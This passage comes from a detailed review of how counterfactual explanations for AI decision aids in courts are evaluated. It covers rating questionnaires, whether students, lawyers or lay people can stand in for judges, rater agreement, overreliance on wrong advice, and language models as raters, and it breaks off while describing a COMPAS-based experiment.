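A questionnaire should define what it means by "useful". The rent model's users might want counterfactuals to check the model, to settle on a percentage, or to write the reasons for a judgment, and an explanation could help with one of these purposes but not another. *Vichara* (2026), which tests language models on Indian appeal judgments, defines a useful explanation for its raters as one that is informative and practically helpful to a legal professional who wants to understand the court's reasoning and apply it at work. Three practising advocates used that definition to rate 100 explanations, and rated clarity separately. The definition would need rewording for a judge who has yet to decide.

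Specific questions also make it easier for experts to object. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), legal experts examined the passages that two techniques had picked out to explain a model's classification of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They found much of the information only weakly relevant to the outcome. Each expert had already practised on ten documents, spending roughly an hour on each decision. The passages were not counterfactuals, so the result does not contradict the Italian ratings, but it shows that lawyers can be critical of explanations when they have time and a precise question.

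Researchers can base their items on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which appeared in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). Users rate eight statements on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The statements cover whether the user understands how the system works, whether the explanation is detailed and complete enough, and whether it is useful for the user's goals. The last statement is the most relevant to a court: "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust [the system]." *Features of Explainability* (2022) adapted the scale for a study of counterfactuals, and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) still uses all eight statements.

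*Measures for explainable AI* states that the scale is for people who have already worked with the system, which the Italian participants had not. The review also offers a companion scale for trust, which includes the statement "I am wary of the [tool]". Researchers score this item in reverse, so someone who agrees with every statement gets a mixed score. The item would therefore have helped to separate the judges' opinion of the model from a general tendency to be positive.

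In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated counterfactuals in 30 scenarios for overall satisfaction and for seven qualities, including feasibility, fairness and completeness. The complexity scale runs from −2 for "too simple" to +2 for "too complex", with the best score in the middle. When overall satisfaction is low, the ratings of individual qualities give some indication of what to fix.

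If the aid lets judges request one counterfactual after another, researchers need to evaluate the whole exchange. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) argue in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* that most earlier scales suit only single explanations, and they developed a scale for a series of explanations. It covers what users learn, how much the exchange helps with their task, whether the exchange meets the goals of explanation, and the quality of the interaction.

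Comments are also worth collecting and reporting. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations should offer under EU data protection law, experts called SHAP charts "somewhat useful" and "too difficult for me". One said that written text was usually easier to understand than plots. A developer can act on that comment, but would not know what to change from a rating of 3 out of 5. Parton and colleagues included a comment box but do not report the responses.

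For the wholesaler's case, a short questionnaire that separates the different kinds of confidence and also records a decision might look like this:

| Question for the judge | What the answer would add |
|---|---|
| Before the explanation: what percentage would you order, and how confident are you in it? | A starting point, with confidence in her own decision |
| What would the model recommend if the tenant had lost 60% of its income instead of 80%? | Understanding, with a right answer |
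| How sure are you that the model would really give the outputs in these examples? | Confidence in the explanation |
| How sure are you that the recommended cut is right for this tenant? | Confidence in the model |
| Which of the three examples would you use, if any, and for what? | Usefulness of each instance |
| What percentage would you order now, and how confident are you in it? | Any change in her decision |

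The question about a 60% loss works only if the answer isn't already in one of the examples. The last question needs a second group of judges who answer it without seeing the counterfactuals, because people also change their minds when they look at a case again. Each judge should answer for several cases, including some where the recommendation is clearly wrong.

The question with a right answer would show when a judge has misread an explanation she likes, a risk that *Measures for explainable AI* also points out. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) adds that tests of understanding are less subjective than users' own reports and easier to compare between studies.

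Adding more rating items to a survey may add little information. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports a study of software that detects fake reviews, in which 166 people answered separate sets of items on satisfaction, understandability, trust and other qualities. The items within each set agreed well with one another, which is what researchers usually check. But satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, so people who were more satisfied with an explanation also tended to say they understood it better. The researchers kept the two measures separate because earlier work treats them as different concepts. If judges' ratings of the two were as highly correlated, asking for both would add almost no information.

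## Who can stand in for judges as raters

Judges are hard to recruit. Jaitley and colleagues contacted federal judges with a questionnaire, and fewer than a quarter answered it. An experiment takes much more time than a questionnaire, so researchers often test explanations on law students, practising lawyers or people recruited online. Whether these people can stand in for judges depends on what the researchers want to find out.

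Substitute raters can be used to choose between two explanations if they rank them in the same order as judges would. Suppose judges would give a counterfactual 4.2 and a SHAP chart 3.8, while students give them 3.5 and 3.1. The students rate both lower, but a developer who relied on their ratings would still choose the explanation that judges prefer.

In a test of understanding, the people standing in for judges should also make the same mistakes judges make. Someone who has never seen a risk score might read "he would have been recommended for release if he were 23" as a forecast of how older men behave. A judge who has used the PSA for years may avoid that mistake but wrongly assume that removing a pending charge always lowers the score.

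Tests of decisions are the most demanding, because substitutes have to respond to advice as judges do. They should move about as far towards a good recommendation as judges would, and be about as likely to reject a bad one. Both responses depend on what a person would have decided without the advice, and training and experience are likely to matter most for that unaided decision.

### Judges and law students on the same appeal

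Law students know some law and are easy to find on a campus. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared them with judges by giving the same case to 31 US federal judges and 91 students at elite law schools. The case had four versions, which varied the law and how sympathetic the defendant was. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy for the defendant but not with the law, while the students' decisions showed the opposite pattern.

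Spamann and Klöhn described the judges' task in an earlier paper, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. The judges had 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal, slightly altered for the experiment. The briefs dealt with one simple legal issue, and the legal factor was a weak precedent. Law professors were wrong about judges too, since they predicted that the precedent would affect the judges more than the defendant's legally irrelevant characteristics would.

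The students also consulted the documents in a different pattern from the judges and gave different written reasons, with strong statistical evidence for both differences. Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions, so the exact size of the sympathy effect is uncertain. But *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021), which reports a similar experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, also found no real effect of precedent.

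These experiments did not involve an AI tool, but they give reason for caution about testing counterfactuals on students. Students might prefer a counterfactual about a prior conviction because the conviction is legally relevant, while a judge's reaction might depend more on what she thinks of the defendant. She may not report this, since the judges' written reasons in the earlier paper did not mention the characteristics that had influenced their decisions. Even a study that recruits real judges therefore has a problem if it relies on what they say about their own decisions.

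Practising lawyers may be better stand-ins for judges than law students. *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?* compared 253 sitting judges with 800 members of the public. Both groups were divided along cultural lines over issues such as climate change and marijuana, but when they interpreted statutes, only the public's answers followed their cultural values. A sample of lawyers resembled the judges in this respect, while law students were closer to the public.

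In their review *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2025) argue that only fairly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges, plausibly apply to real courts. They report that lay people behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks. Lay people may still be able to stand in for judges in finding the changed feature in a counterfactual, which is hardly a legal task, but deciding what the change should mean for a defendant is a legal task.

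### Therapists and lay people with counterfactuals

The most relevant comparison of experts and lay people using counterfactuals comes from medicine. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, recruited seven therapists, with almost 13 years of experience on average, and ten students with no experience of stroke rehabilitation. Participants watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink, and scored how far the patients could move and whether they compensated with other parts of the body, for example by leaning.

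For each video, participants first gave their own assessment, then saw the AI's score with an explanation and could change their answer. In one condition, the explanation was a chart of the three features with the largest SHAP values. The other condition added written counterfactuals generated with DiCE, such as how much smaller a shoulder movement would have to be for the AI to give a lower score. Every participant saw eight cases in each condition, and the AI was wrong in five of the eight.

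Lee and Chew measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a person's positive answers that are correct with the share of true positives the person finds. The table gives this score out of 100. The last three rows show the number of decisions of each kind with and without counterfactuals, using totals derived from the three-to-five split.

| Result | Therapists | Lay people |
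|---|---|---|
| Fall in F1 after wrong advice, chart only | 8.6 | 18.0 |
| Fall in F1 after wrong advice, chart and counterfactuals | 2.8 | 14.0 |
| Extra rejections of wrong advice with counterfactuals | 11 of 35 | 28 of 50 |
| Extra rejections of right advice with counterfactuals | 6 of 21 | 4 of 30 |
| Net gain in right decisions with counterfactuals | 5 of 56 | 24 of 80 |

In the first two rows, lay people seem like reasonable substitutes for choosing an explanation. Counterfactuals reduced the harm from wrong advice by similar amounts in both groups, 5.8 points for therapists and 4.0 for lay people. But lay people would have been a poor guide to the size of that harm, because even with counterfactuals, wrong advice lowered their performance five times as much as the therapists'.

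The two groups also agreed in their ratings. Both found the version without counterfactuals more useful and easier to use, and would rather use it in practice. Average trust was about 74 out of 100 for the chart alone and 45 with counterfactuals. In this case, lay people would have correctly predicted what therapists liked. But both groups gave higher ratings to the version that left them more vulnerable to wrong advice, so even a perfect substitute for an expert rater would have done the same.

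Counterfactuals also affected the decisions of therapists and lay people differently, which a study with lay people alone would have missed. With counterfactuals, therapists rejected wrong advice more often in 31% of the possible cases, but they also rejected right advice more often in 29%. They seem to have become more doubtful of advice in general. The lay people's figures were 56% and 13%, which looks much more like learning to tell good advice from bad.

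Doubting advice in general helps when five of every eight recommendations are wrong. The model normally did much better, with F1 scores of 93 for range of movement and 79 for compensation. If its advice had been right four times in five and people had reacted at the same rates, counterfactuals would have led the therapists to make about 17 fewer right decisions in every 100 and made little net difference for lay people.

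These counts are small and hard to reconcile with the F1 scores. If lay people rejected wrong advice 28 more times out of 50, their fall in performance should have shrunk by more than four points, unless their first assessments already differed between the two conditions. The F1 comparison is more reliable because it compares each group's answers with its own answers before the advice. The counterfactual version also had more to read and took 18 seconds longer per case, so some of its effect may have come from slowing people down.

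### When experts and lay people favour different explanations

A much larger study suggests that even the ranking of explanations can change with expertise. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin conditions. Participants saw the AI's prediction either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images, or a text written by a language model. None of the explanations was a counterfactual.

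When the AI was right, the texts raised lay people's accuracy the most, by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. They also lowered it the most when the AI was wrong, by 21.1 points compared with 14.6. Over all cases, the texts helped lay people the most. They helped physicians the least, with a gain of 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, though that difference could be due to chance. A developer who tested only lay people would have chosen the texts, the explanation that helped physicians the least.

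Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, because a physician can check an explanation against a diagnosis she already has in mind, while a lay person uses it to form an opinion. Another possible explanation is that the physicians' accuracy without the AI was already too low to fall much. They had to name the disease, and their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The lay people only had to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and they got 70% right without help.

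The researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This is better evidence that experience matters, and another case in which students were poor substitutes for professionals in their field.

*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the courts. It tested a machine learning version of RisCanvi, the risk assessment instrument used by the Catalan justice department. Participants predicted whether people released from prison would return for a new crime within two years. Some participants were recruited from the public through a crowdsourcing platform, and others were chosen for their background, including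 professionals who work with RisCanvi.

The instrument improved predictions in every group, but professionals did better overall. A study of lay people alone would therefore have correctly shown that the instrument helps, but not how well its real users perform with it. Some of the professionals' advantage may have come from familiarity with this particular instrument, which a judge from another country would lack. The study also concerned the instrument's predictions, so it cannot show whether professionals and lay people would prefer the same explanations.

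On this evidence, lay people are most useful early on, when they can find confusing sentences and impossible profiles before a judge has to spend time on them. For choosing between explanations, an easy precaution is to have a few judges and a larger group of lawyers rate the same ten or so examples. If the two groups rank them similarly, the lawyers can rate the rest. There is no good evidence that anyone can replace judges in studies that measure reliance.

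### Legal experts and automatic scores

Practising lawyers already rate explanations in research on legal AI. For *Vichara*, a paper named after a system that predicts the outcome of Indian appeals, three advocates with seven or eight years of experience read 25 explanations from each of four language models. Besides clarity and usefulness, they scored "linking", or how well the explanation connected the facts to the predicted outcome, from 1 to 5.

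The researchers also used automatic metrics, which compare each explanation with one written by a legal expert. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the two texts share, and BLEU measures how many sequences of words they share. The table shows the advocates' usefulness ratings and the automatic scores for 56 Supreme Court cases.

| Model | Usefulness, advocates | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
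| GPT-4o mini | 4.37 | 33.9 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.85 | 32.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.33 | 36.1 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.29 | 31.2 | 1.9 |

The advocates clearly preferred GPT-4o mini, while Qwen2.5-7B came first on these metrics and most of the others. The advocates' preference is easier to believe here because Vichara's explanations follow a fixed order, from the facts and legal issues to the reasoning and conclusion, and the experts' texts do not. A good explanation can therefore share few words with the expert text it is compared with, which makes word overlap a worse substitute for judges than even imperfect human raters.

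### What kappa measures

The advocates' usefulness ratings had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63. Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of cases in which the raters agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two lawyers label ten explanations useful or not useful, and they agree on eight. If each calls five useful, they would agree on half by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.6. If each calls nine useful, they would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is −0.11. Raters who call nearly everything useful can therefore agree most of the time and still provide no evidence that they can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

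Fleiss' kappa works for three or more raters and treats all differences as equally serious, so a 4 and a 5 disagree as much as a 1 and a 5. On a five-point scale, 0.63 is therefore quite high. Kappa was 0.66 for clarity and 0.70 for linking. The three dermatologists who scored the explanations for Xu and colleagues, also from 1 to 5, reached only 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for informativeness.

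High agreement makes the advocates' ratings more reliable, in that three similar advocates would probably give similar scores, but it doesn't show how judges would rate the models. The advocates had the same profession, similar lengths of experience and the same written guidelines, which defined each score from 1 to 5. Three judges could agree just as closely and still rank the models in a different order from the advocates.

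### Agreement and faithfulness

Experts can also agree that an explanation reads well without knowing whether it is faithful, that is, whether it reflects how the model reached its output. Vichara predicts the outcome by summarising the court's ruling from the case document and comparing the summary with what the appellant asked for. A language model then writes the explanation, with the predicted outcome as part of its input. The advocates saw the case document, the prediction and the explanation, so they could judge whether the legal reasoning supported the outcome, but the system had not used that reasoning to reach it. Under their guidelines, a persuasive defence of a wrong prediction could earn a 5 for linking.

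The passages from European Court of Human Rights cases in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* had the opposite problem. The researchers tested the faithfulness of the two techniques, MaRC and ISR, by measuring how well the model's confidence held up when they gave it only the selected passages, and how far it fell when they removed those passages. MaRC scored 0.61 and 0.78 on these two tests, the best of all the methods, while passages chosen at random scored 0.25 and 0.45.

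A legal expert then read the passages from ten cases, without the rest of the text. She judged whether they supported the finding of a violation and whether they were enough to infer one. MaRC's passages failed both tests in seven cases, and ISR's in nine. Many were fragments, such as a string of section numbers or half a clause with no verb. Another expert, who had selected passages from the same cases by hand for comparison, chose fewer and longer ones, often whole paragraphs that kept the order of events.

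It is not certain that the model relied on the fragments, because neither technique came out best when the researchers removed the highest-scoring words and retrained the model. If the model did rely on them, the expert's low opinion counts against the model, and a smoother explanation would only have hidden the problem. The main ratings also came from one expert, so agreement between raters cannot be measured for them. The researchers put the cost of the expert work at thousands of euros, so lawyers are not a cheap substitute for judges either.

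In the training phase, several experts judged each passage separately. For MaRC's passages, they reached 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa. They found that only 13 of 159 passages supported the outcome. Although the experts had agreed well, the researchers later dropped this part of the evaluation because single passages conveyed so little.

Counterfactuals have an advantage here because anyone with access to the model can check them by changing the input and running it again. Experts are still needed to assess whether the altered case is realistic and whether the change matters in law, but their opinion of what the model would do can't replace running it. Three experienced judges might well agree, wrongly, that the 21-year-old with 12 points on the PSA would get a lower new-arrest score without his pending charge.

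## What lay ratings say about understanding and decisions

Lay people cannot replace judges in a study of reliance, but researchers can recruit hundreds of them, enough to check whether the explanations participants rate highly also help them.

### What people like in a counterfactual

In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues asked 206 people to rate 30 counterfactuals, each describing how someone could get a better outcome. They based these on the output of counterfactual algorithms run on standard datasets, including ones about income and diabetes, and altered some so that the quality varied widely. In one, a 31-year-old divorced woman with a high-school education, who works 20 hours a week, would have to get a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. Worse ones involved changing things like age or place of birth.

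Participants' satisfaction with the explanations averaged only 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 6, while understandability, one of seven other qualities they rated, averaged 4.82. So they had little trouble with the wording but found many of the explanations poor, as the researchers intended.

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* reports a regression on the same ratings. For each quality, it estimates how much satisfaction changes with one extra point, if the other scores stay the same:

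| Quality | What a high score means | Change in satisfaction per point |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome | 0.36 |
| Feasibility | The changes are realistic and practical | 0.36 |
| Completeness | The explanation is sufficient | 0.17 |
| Complexity | The explanation is more complex | 0.08 |
| Consistency | Its parts do not contradict each other | 0.07 |
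| Fairness | It is unbiased and avoids sensitive features | 0.02 |
| Understandability | The wording is easy to follow | −0.07 |

Together, the seven qualities account for about three-quarters of the variation in satisfaction.

This result is partly due to the wording of the questions. For satisfaction, participants rated whether the scenario "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome". A scenario can't do that if nobody can make the change it describes or if the change wouldn't work, so feasibility and trust were bound to affect the ratings.

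Raters may have considered fairness despite its low figure. Every scenario with a low fairness score also had a low satisfaction score. When the researchers left feasibility and trust out of the regression, the figure for fairness rose to 0.18 and the figure for completeness rose to 0.41. The qualities overlap so much that raters seem to have formed a general impression and scored most of the items from it.

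Lay satisfaction ratings would be a poor guide to which counterfactuals a judge should see. Lowering a counterfactual's feasibility from 5 to 1 lowers its predicted satisfaction by 1.4 points, so a developer who relied on these ratings would tend to discard most counterfactuals about age or a criminal record, which a judge may still want to see.

Raters' backgrounds may matter too. People with medical or machine learning experience had different rating patterns from the rest, but the researchers tested six background variables, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

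### Satisfaction and accuracy in a drink-driving task

High ratings would still be informative if people learned more from the explanations they liked. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested this with 127 people and a simulated app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula to five features: units drunk, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person has eaten.

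One group read counterfactuals, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another read causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank four units. A control group learned only that he was over the limit. Everyone first predicted the app's answer in 40 cases, seeing the right answer and their group's text after each one. They then predicted its answer in 40 new cases with no help.

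| Measure | Counterfactual | Causal | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals improved accuracy by 4.6 percentage points over the outcome alone, or about four cases in 80. This effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Counterfactuals had no clear advantage in accuracy over causal explanations, but people were much more satisfied with counterfactuals and trusted the app more. The ratings therefore suggest a large difference between the two kinds of explanation, although people learned about the same amount from each.

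The control group's scores are more troubling. Its members saw nothing that most readers would call an explanation, yet their satisfaction did not differ significantly from the counterfactual group's. On the eight-item scale, the control group averaged 3.2 out of 5 per item and the counterfactual group 3.5. A bare recommendation might therefore have scored about as well as the counterfactuals in the Italian rent survey. A developer who went by average satisfaction alone would also have replaced the causal explanations with no explanation.

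In all three groups, people predicted better when the question concerned gender or a full stomach than when it concerned a quantity such as weight, and they improved between the two halves of the experiment only on those two features. Judges may likewise find it easier to learn how a pending charge, which is either present or absent, affects a score than how a percentage of lost income affects a rent cut.

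### Better decisions without better predictions

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, followed this up in four experiments with 731 people. Some participants used the alcohol app, and others used an invented chemical safety app with the same numbers under unfamiliar names. For example, units of alcohol became a chemical's pH. Everyone first read 16 cases with the app's decision and either a counterfactual or a causal explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then answered 16 new cases without explanations.

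In one experiment, participants rated counterfactual explanations clearly more helpful than the other kind. But when they then had to predict an app's decisions in new cases, they were equally accurate and equally confident after either kind.

In another experiment, participants imagined that each new case was their own and decided whether they would drive, or handle the chemical. Those who read counterfactuals made the right decision more often. Their preference for counterfactuals was weaker this time and could be due to chance.

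Celar and Byrne think both results can hold because people use counterfactuals mainly to plan what to do. A counterfactual brings to mind both what happened and what could have happened. Thinking about both takes effort, and the extra information may be more useful to someone who has to act than to someone who only has to guess an app's output.

Another, less flattering explanation is that counterfactuals made people more willing to drive or to handle the chemical, whether or not it was safe. People who had read them did better than the others by about 15 percentage points when it was safe and worse by about 8 points when it was unsafe. They must have learned something, because their willingness rose more in the safe cases, but their accuracy rose by only about 3.5 points overall.

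Celar and Byrne suggest instead that explanations work best when they mention the bad outcome, as a counterfactual does when the real outcome was good. Both could be true. But a gain from greater willingness is not always an improvement, since driving over the limit is a far worse mistake than paying for an unnecessary taxi. In court, if judges had been too strict, a counterfactual that made them more willing to release everybody would improve their accuracy without helping them distinguish between defendants.

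The contrast between the two experiments is also less certain than it looks, because Celar and Byrne did not directly test whether counterfactuals help more with decisions than with predictions. If the two kinds of explanation helped equally with decisions, a gain at least as large as the one observed would still occur by chance about one time in thirty.

### When the app was always wrong

In the remaining two experiments, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision and explanation, so that drinking less could put a person over the limit. Counterfactuals then had no clear advantage over causal explanations in ratings or accuracy. People rated the explanations far less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, presumably because they could recognise nonsense about drinking but not about pH. This supports using ratings, at least from people who know the subject, and is a reason to collect them from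 judges.

The predictions are harder to interpret. For alcohol, people matched the faulty app in only 42% of the new cases, though they had just seen 16 examples of it getting things backwards. They seem to have predicted what a sensible app would do. A judge who has to predict a risk assessment instrument's recommendation might likewise answer from her own view of the defendant. She would score well whenever the recommendation matched her view, whether or not she understood the instrument. To test understanding, researchers need cases where the instrument's results are counterintuitive, such as the 21-year-old whose pending charge makes no difference to his PSA scores.

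An app that is always wrong is also easier to catch than one that is wrong one time in ten, so these experiments show little about how well people spot occasional errors.

### Counterfactuals compared with no explanation

Celar and Byrne had no control group, so they could not show whether either kind of explanation was better than none. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) included one in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. They asked 236 people to estimate the prices of Dutch houses with help from a model that used ten features. Some participants saw only the model's price. Others also saw SHAP scores, or a counterfactual in which the model's price would be €50,000 lower. The counterfactual gave either a single new value or a range for each changed feature.

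Counterfactuals with single values, the usual kind, did not significantly improve people's estimates or their ability to predict what price the model would give. They also did not change how often people let the model decide for them. Counterfactuals with ranges improved people's estimates and led them to let the model decide more often, but did not help them predict the model's price.

These results fit a small benefit from ordinary counterfactuals better than no benefit. Counterfactuals with single values improved estimates about three-quarters as much as those with ranges, and the difference between the two was not significant. The improvement with single values narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08). The task was also harder than the one with the alcohol app, because it had twice as many features and participants had to estimate a price instead of choosing yes or no.

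Relying more on the model probably helped people here, because their own estimates tended to be less accurate than the model's. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so they could not test whether people shown ranges would also have trusted an inaccurate model more.

### Preferring the less useful explanation

In Lee and Chew's study, therapists and students preferred the version that made them more likely to follow wrong advice, and Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar gap between ratings and results when lay people predicted reoffending. An older study suggests that preferences also depend on the task people are doing when researchers ask for them. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals, along with a simulated AI's judgments of whether the fat content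 was above a given percentage. The AI was right three times in four. It explained its answers with either four photographs of meals it treated as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised, neither of which is a counterfactual explanation.

In one experiment, participants knew the meals' true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They preferred the photographs to the ingredient lists and trusted them more. In another, participants made their own judgements of the meals with the AI's advice. They preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but recognised the AI's mistakes better with the photographs. For example, the AI showed pictures of sweet potato fries for a plate of churros with chocolate, which made its mistake easy to see.

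Buçinca and colleagues argue that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a real decision can ignore it. A judge with a full list of hearings has strong reason to do so. A questionnaire that asks her to work through a counterfactual and then rate it may therefore measure attention she would not give it in court. Buçinca and colleagues also ran a think-aloud study and concluded that talking through a decision can make people think harder than usual, so think-aloud results from judges need the same caution.

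More trust can even contribute to overreliance. *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* (Matschak, Ilja and colleagues, 2026) tested feature-based explanations with 200 people who sorted items by price. The explanations directly reduced harmful uses of the AI's advice. But they also made people see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the result, and both perceptions increased overreliance.

### Explanations across many studies

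Experiments use such different tasks that it helps to look at many together. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), the newest meta-analysis, covers 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options. People with an AI and its explanations did better than people with no help, but their gain over people who had only the AI's advice was small. Studies with a higher risk of bias also tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller.

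In a meta-analysis, Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. This doesn't establish that they are equally good, partly because the counterfactual category includes "anchor" explanations, which describe changes that would not alter the prediction. Still, nothing in the meta-analysis suggests that just replacing a SHAP chart with a counterfactual would lead to much better decisions.

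One possible reason for the small gains is that most experiments never let people find out when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, comparing people working with an AI to the better of the two working alone. When people got explanations but weren't told the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, it did better by 0.30, though the interval around that estimate includes zero.

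Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Röber and colleagues gave everyone feedback in the first two parts of their experiment by telling them the true price after each house, but ordinary counterfactuals still made no clear difference.

If Berger and colleagues are right, courts are a difficult setting for explanations. A judge may learn months later, or never, that someone she released missed a court date, and she can't learn whether someone she kept in jail would have come back to court.

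Explanations may also add too little to what people already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, people had to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people had to tell whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations contained hardly any useful information they didn't already have. A counterfactual that prompts a judge to check an entry in the record may add something, but often it will only repeat that the defendant's record counts against him.

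### Language models as raters

Collecting human ratings is slow, and the survey of 30 scenarios took people 42 minutes on average. Domnich and colleagues therefore tested whether language models could predict the ratings. They averaged people's scores for each scenario and quality and sorted the averages into low, medium and high. GPT-4, with no training on the ratings, picked the right category up to 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Two Llama models trained on part of the ratings reached 85%.

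In that test, the trained models had learned from other ratings of the same scenarios, which helps a lot when most of the qualities rise and fall together. When the researchers left six whole scenarios out of the training data, the best model reached 81%.

This average hides important weaknesses. On the six new scenarios, the model was always right about understandability, but this was easy because no scenario had an average rating below 3.9. It was right about feasibility two-thirds of the time and about trust only half the time, which was no better than before its training. Feasibility and trust are the two qualities most closely linked to satisfaction. With only six scenarios, though, each answer shifts these figures by 17 percentage points.

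The researchers also trained the larger Llama model to imitate four individual participants. It reached between 87% and 90% for three of them and 66% for the fourth. In principle, a developer could train a model on a particular judge's ratings, but some judges would probably be much harder to imitate than others.

Models without such training did much worse in a 2026 study by Wang, Feldhus and colleagues. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* examined whether language models write worse explanations after being compressed to make them cheaper to run. The counterfactuals were short texts edited to make the model give a different answer. Forty-eight people rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and coherence, and three other language models rated explanations of the same examples. For the counterfactuals, the three models' ratings correlated only weakly with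 people's, and sometimes negatively.

The widest gap was for the counterfactuals from the largest uncompressed model. People rated their trustworthiness 4.30 on average, the highest of the twelve versions tested. DeepSeek-R1, one of the three models used as raters, rated it 2.20, its second-lowest score.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the differences in quality may have been too subtle for the models. That seems unlikely, because people's average ratings ranged from 2.69 to 4.30 and the human raters agreed with each other fairly well. But the correlations are based on only twelve pairs of averages, so a correlation has to be above about 0.58 to be statistically significant. The study therefore cannot rule out moderate agreement between the models and people.

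The two studies are compatible. Domnich and colleagues deliberately included very good and very bad scenarios, and their best results came from models trained on human scores. To get similar results for a court aid, a developer would need ratings from judges to train the model and more to test it.

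## An experiment on predicting reoffending with counterfactuals

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the experiment with lay people that comes closest to a judge's work before trial. They recruited 559 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and asked each of them to rate the risk of 30 defendants. The participants also rated the explanations, so the researchers could check whether those who found an explanation useful predicted better.

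### The COMPAS data

The defendants were real people from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had collected their records in 2016 to test COMPAS for racial bias. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then searched court records up to April 2016. For most of their analysis, they counted a person as having reoffended if police arrested them for a new offence within two years. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date.

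Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. The company behind COMPAS defended its scores using other measures of fairness, and the data became a standard test for research on the subject.

Most of that research used the files as they were. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the two-year file includes people who were scored too late to be followed for two full years, but only those who reoffended. This wrongly added 998 reoffenders and raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Ibrahim and colleagues mention no correction, and their sample of 6,159 defendants is close in size to ProPublica's sample of 6,172, which had a reoffending rate of 45.5%. Their data therefore probably contain the same error. The error would affect every group in the experiment, so it doesn't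 favor one explanation over another.

### What each group saw

Ibrahim and colleagues trained their own model on six features: age, prior convictions, juvenile felony charges, juvenile misdemeanour charges, the type of offence, and whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. The model scored 0.68 on the standard measure of accuracy, about the same as COMPAS and the PSA. Each participant read profiles with these six features plus the defendant's race and gender, which the model did not use. For each profile, they answered "How likely is this person to commit another crime before trial?" on a scale from 0 to 10.

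The researchers divided participants into six groups:

- No advice: only the profile.
- Unexplained advice: the profile and the model's score, also from 0 to 10.
- Diverse counterfactuals: the score and three counterfactual instances generated with DiCE, in which any of the six features could change.
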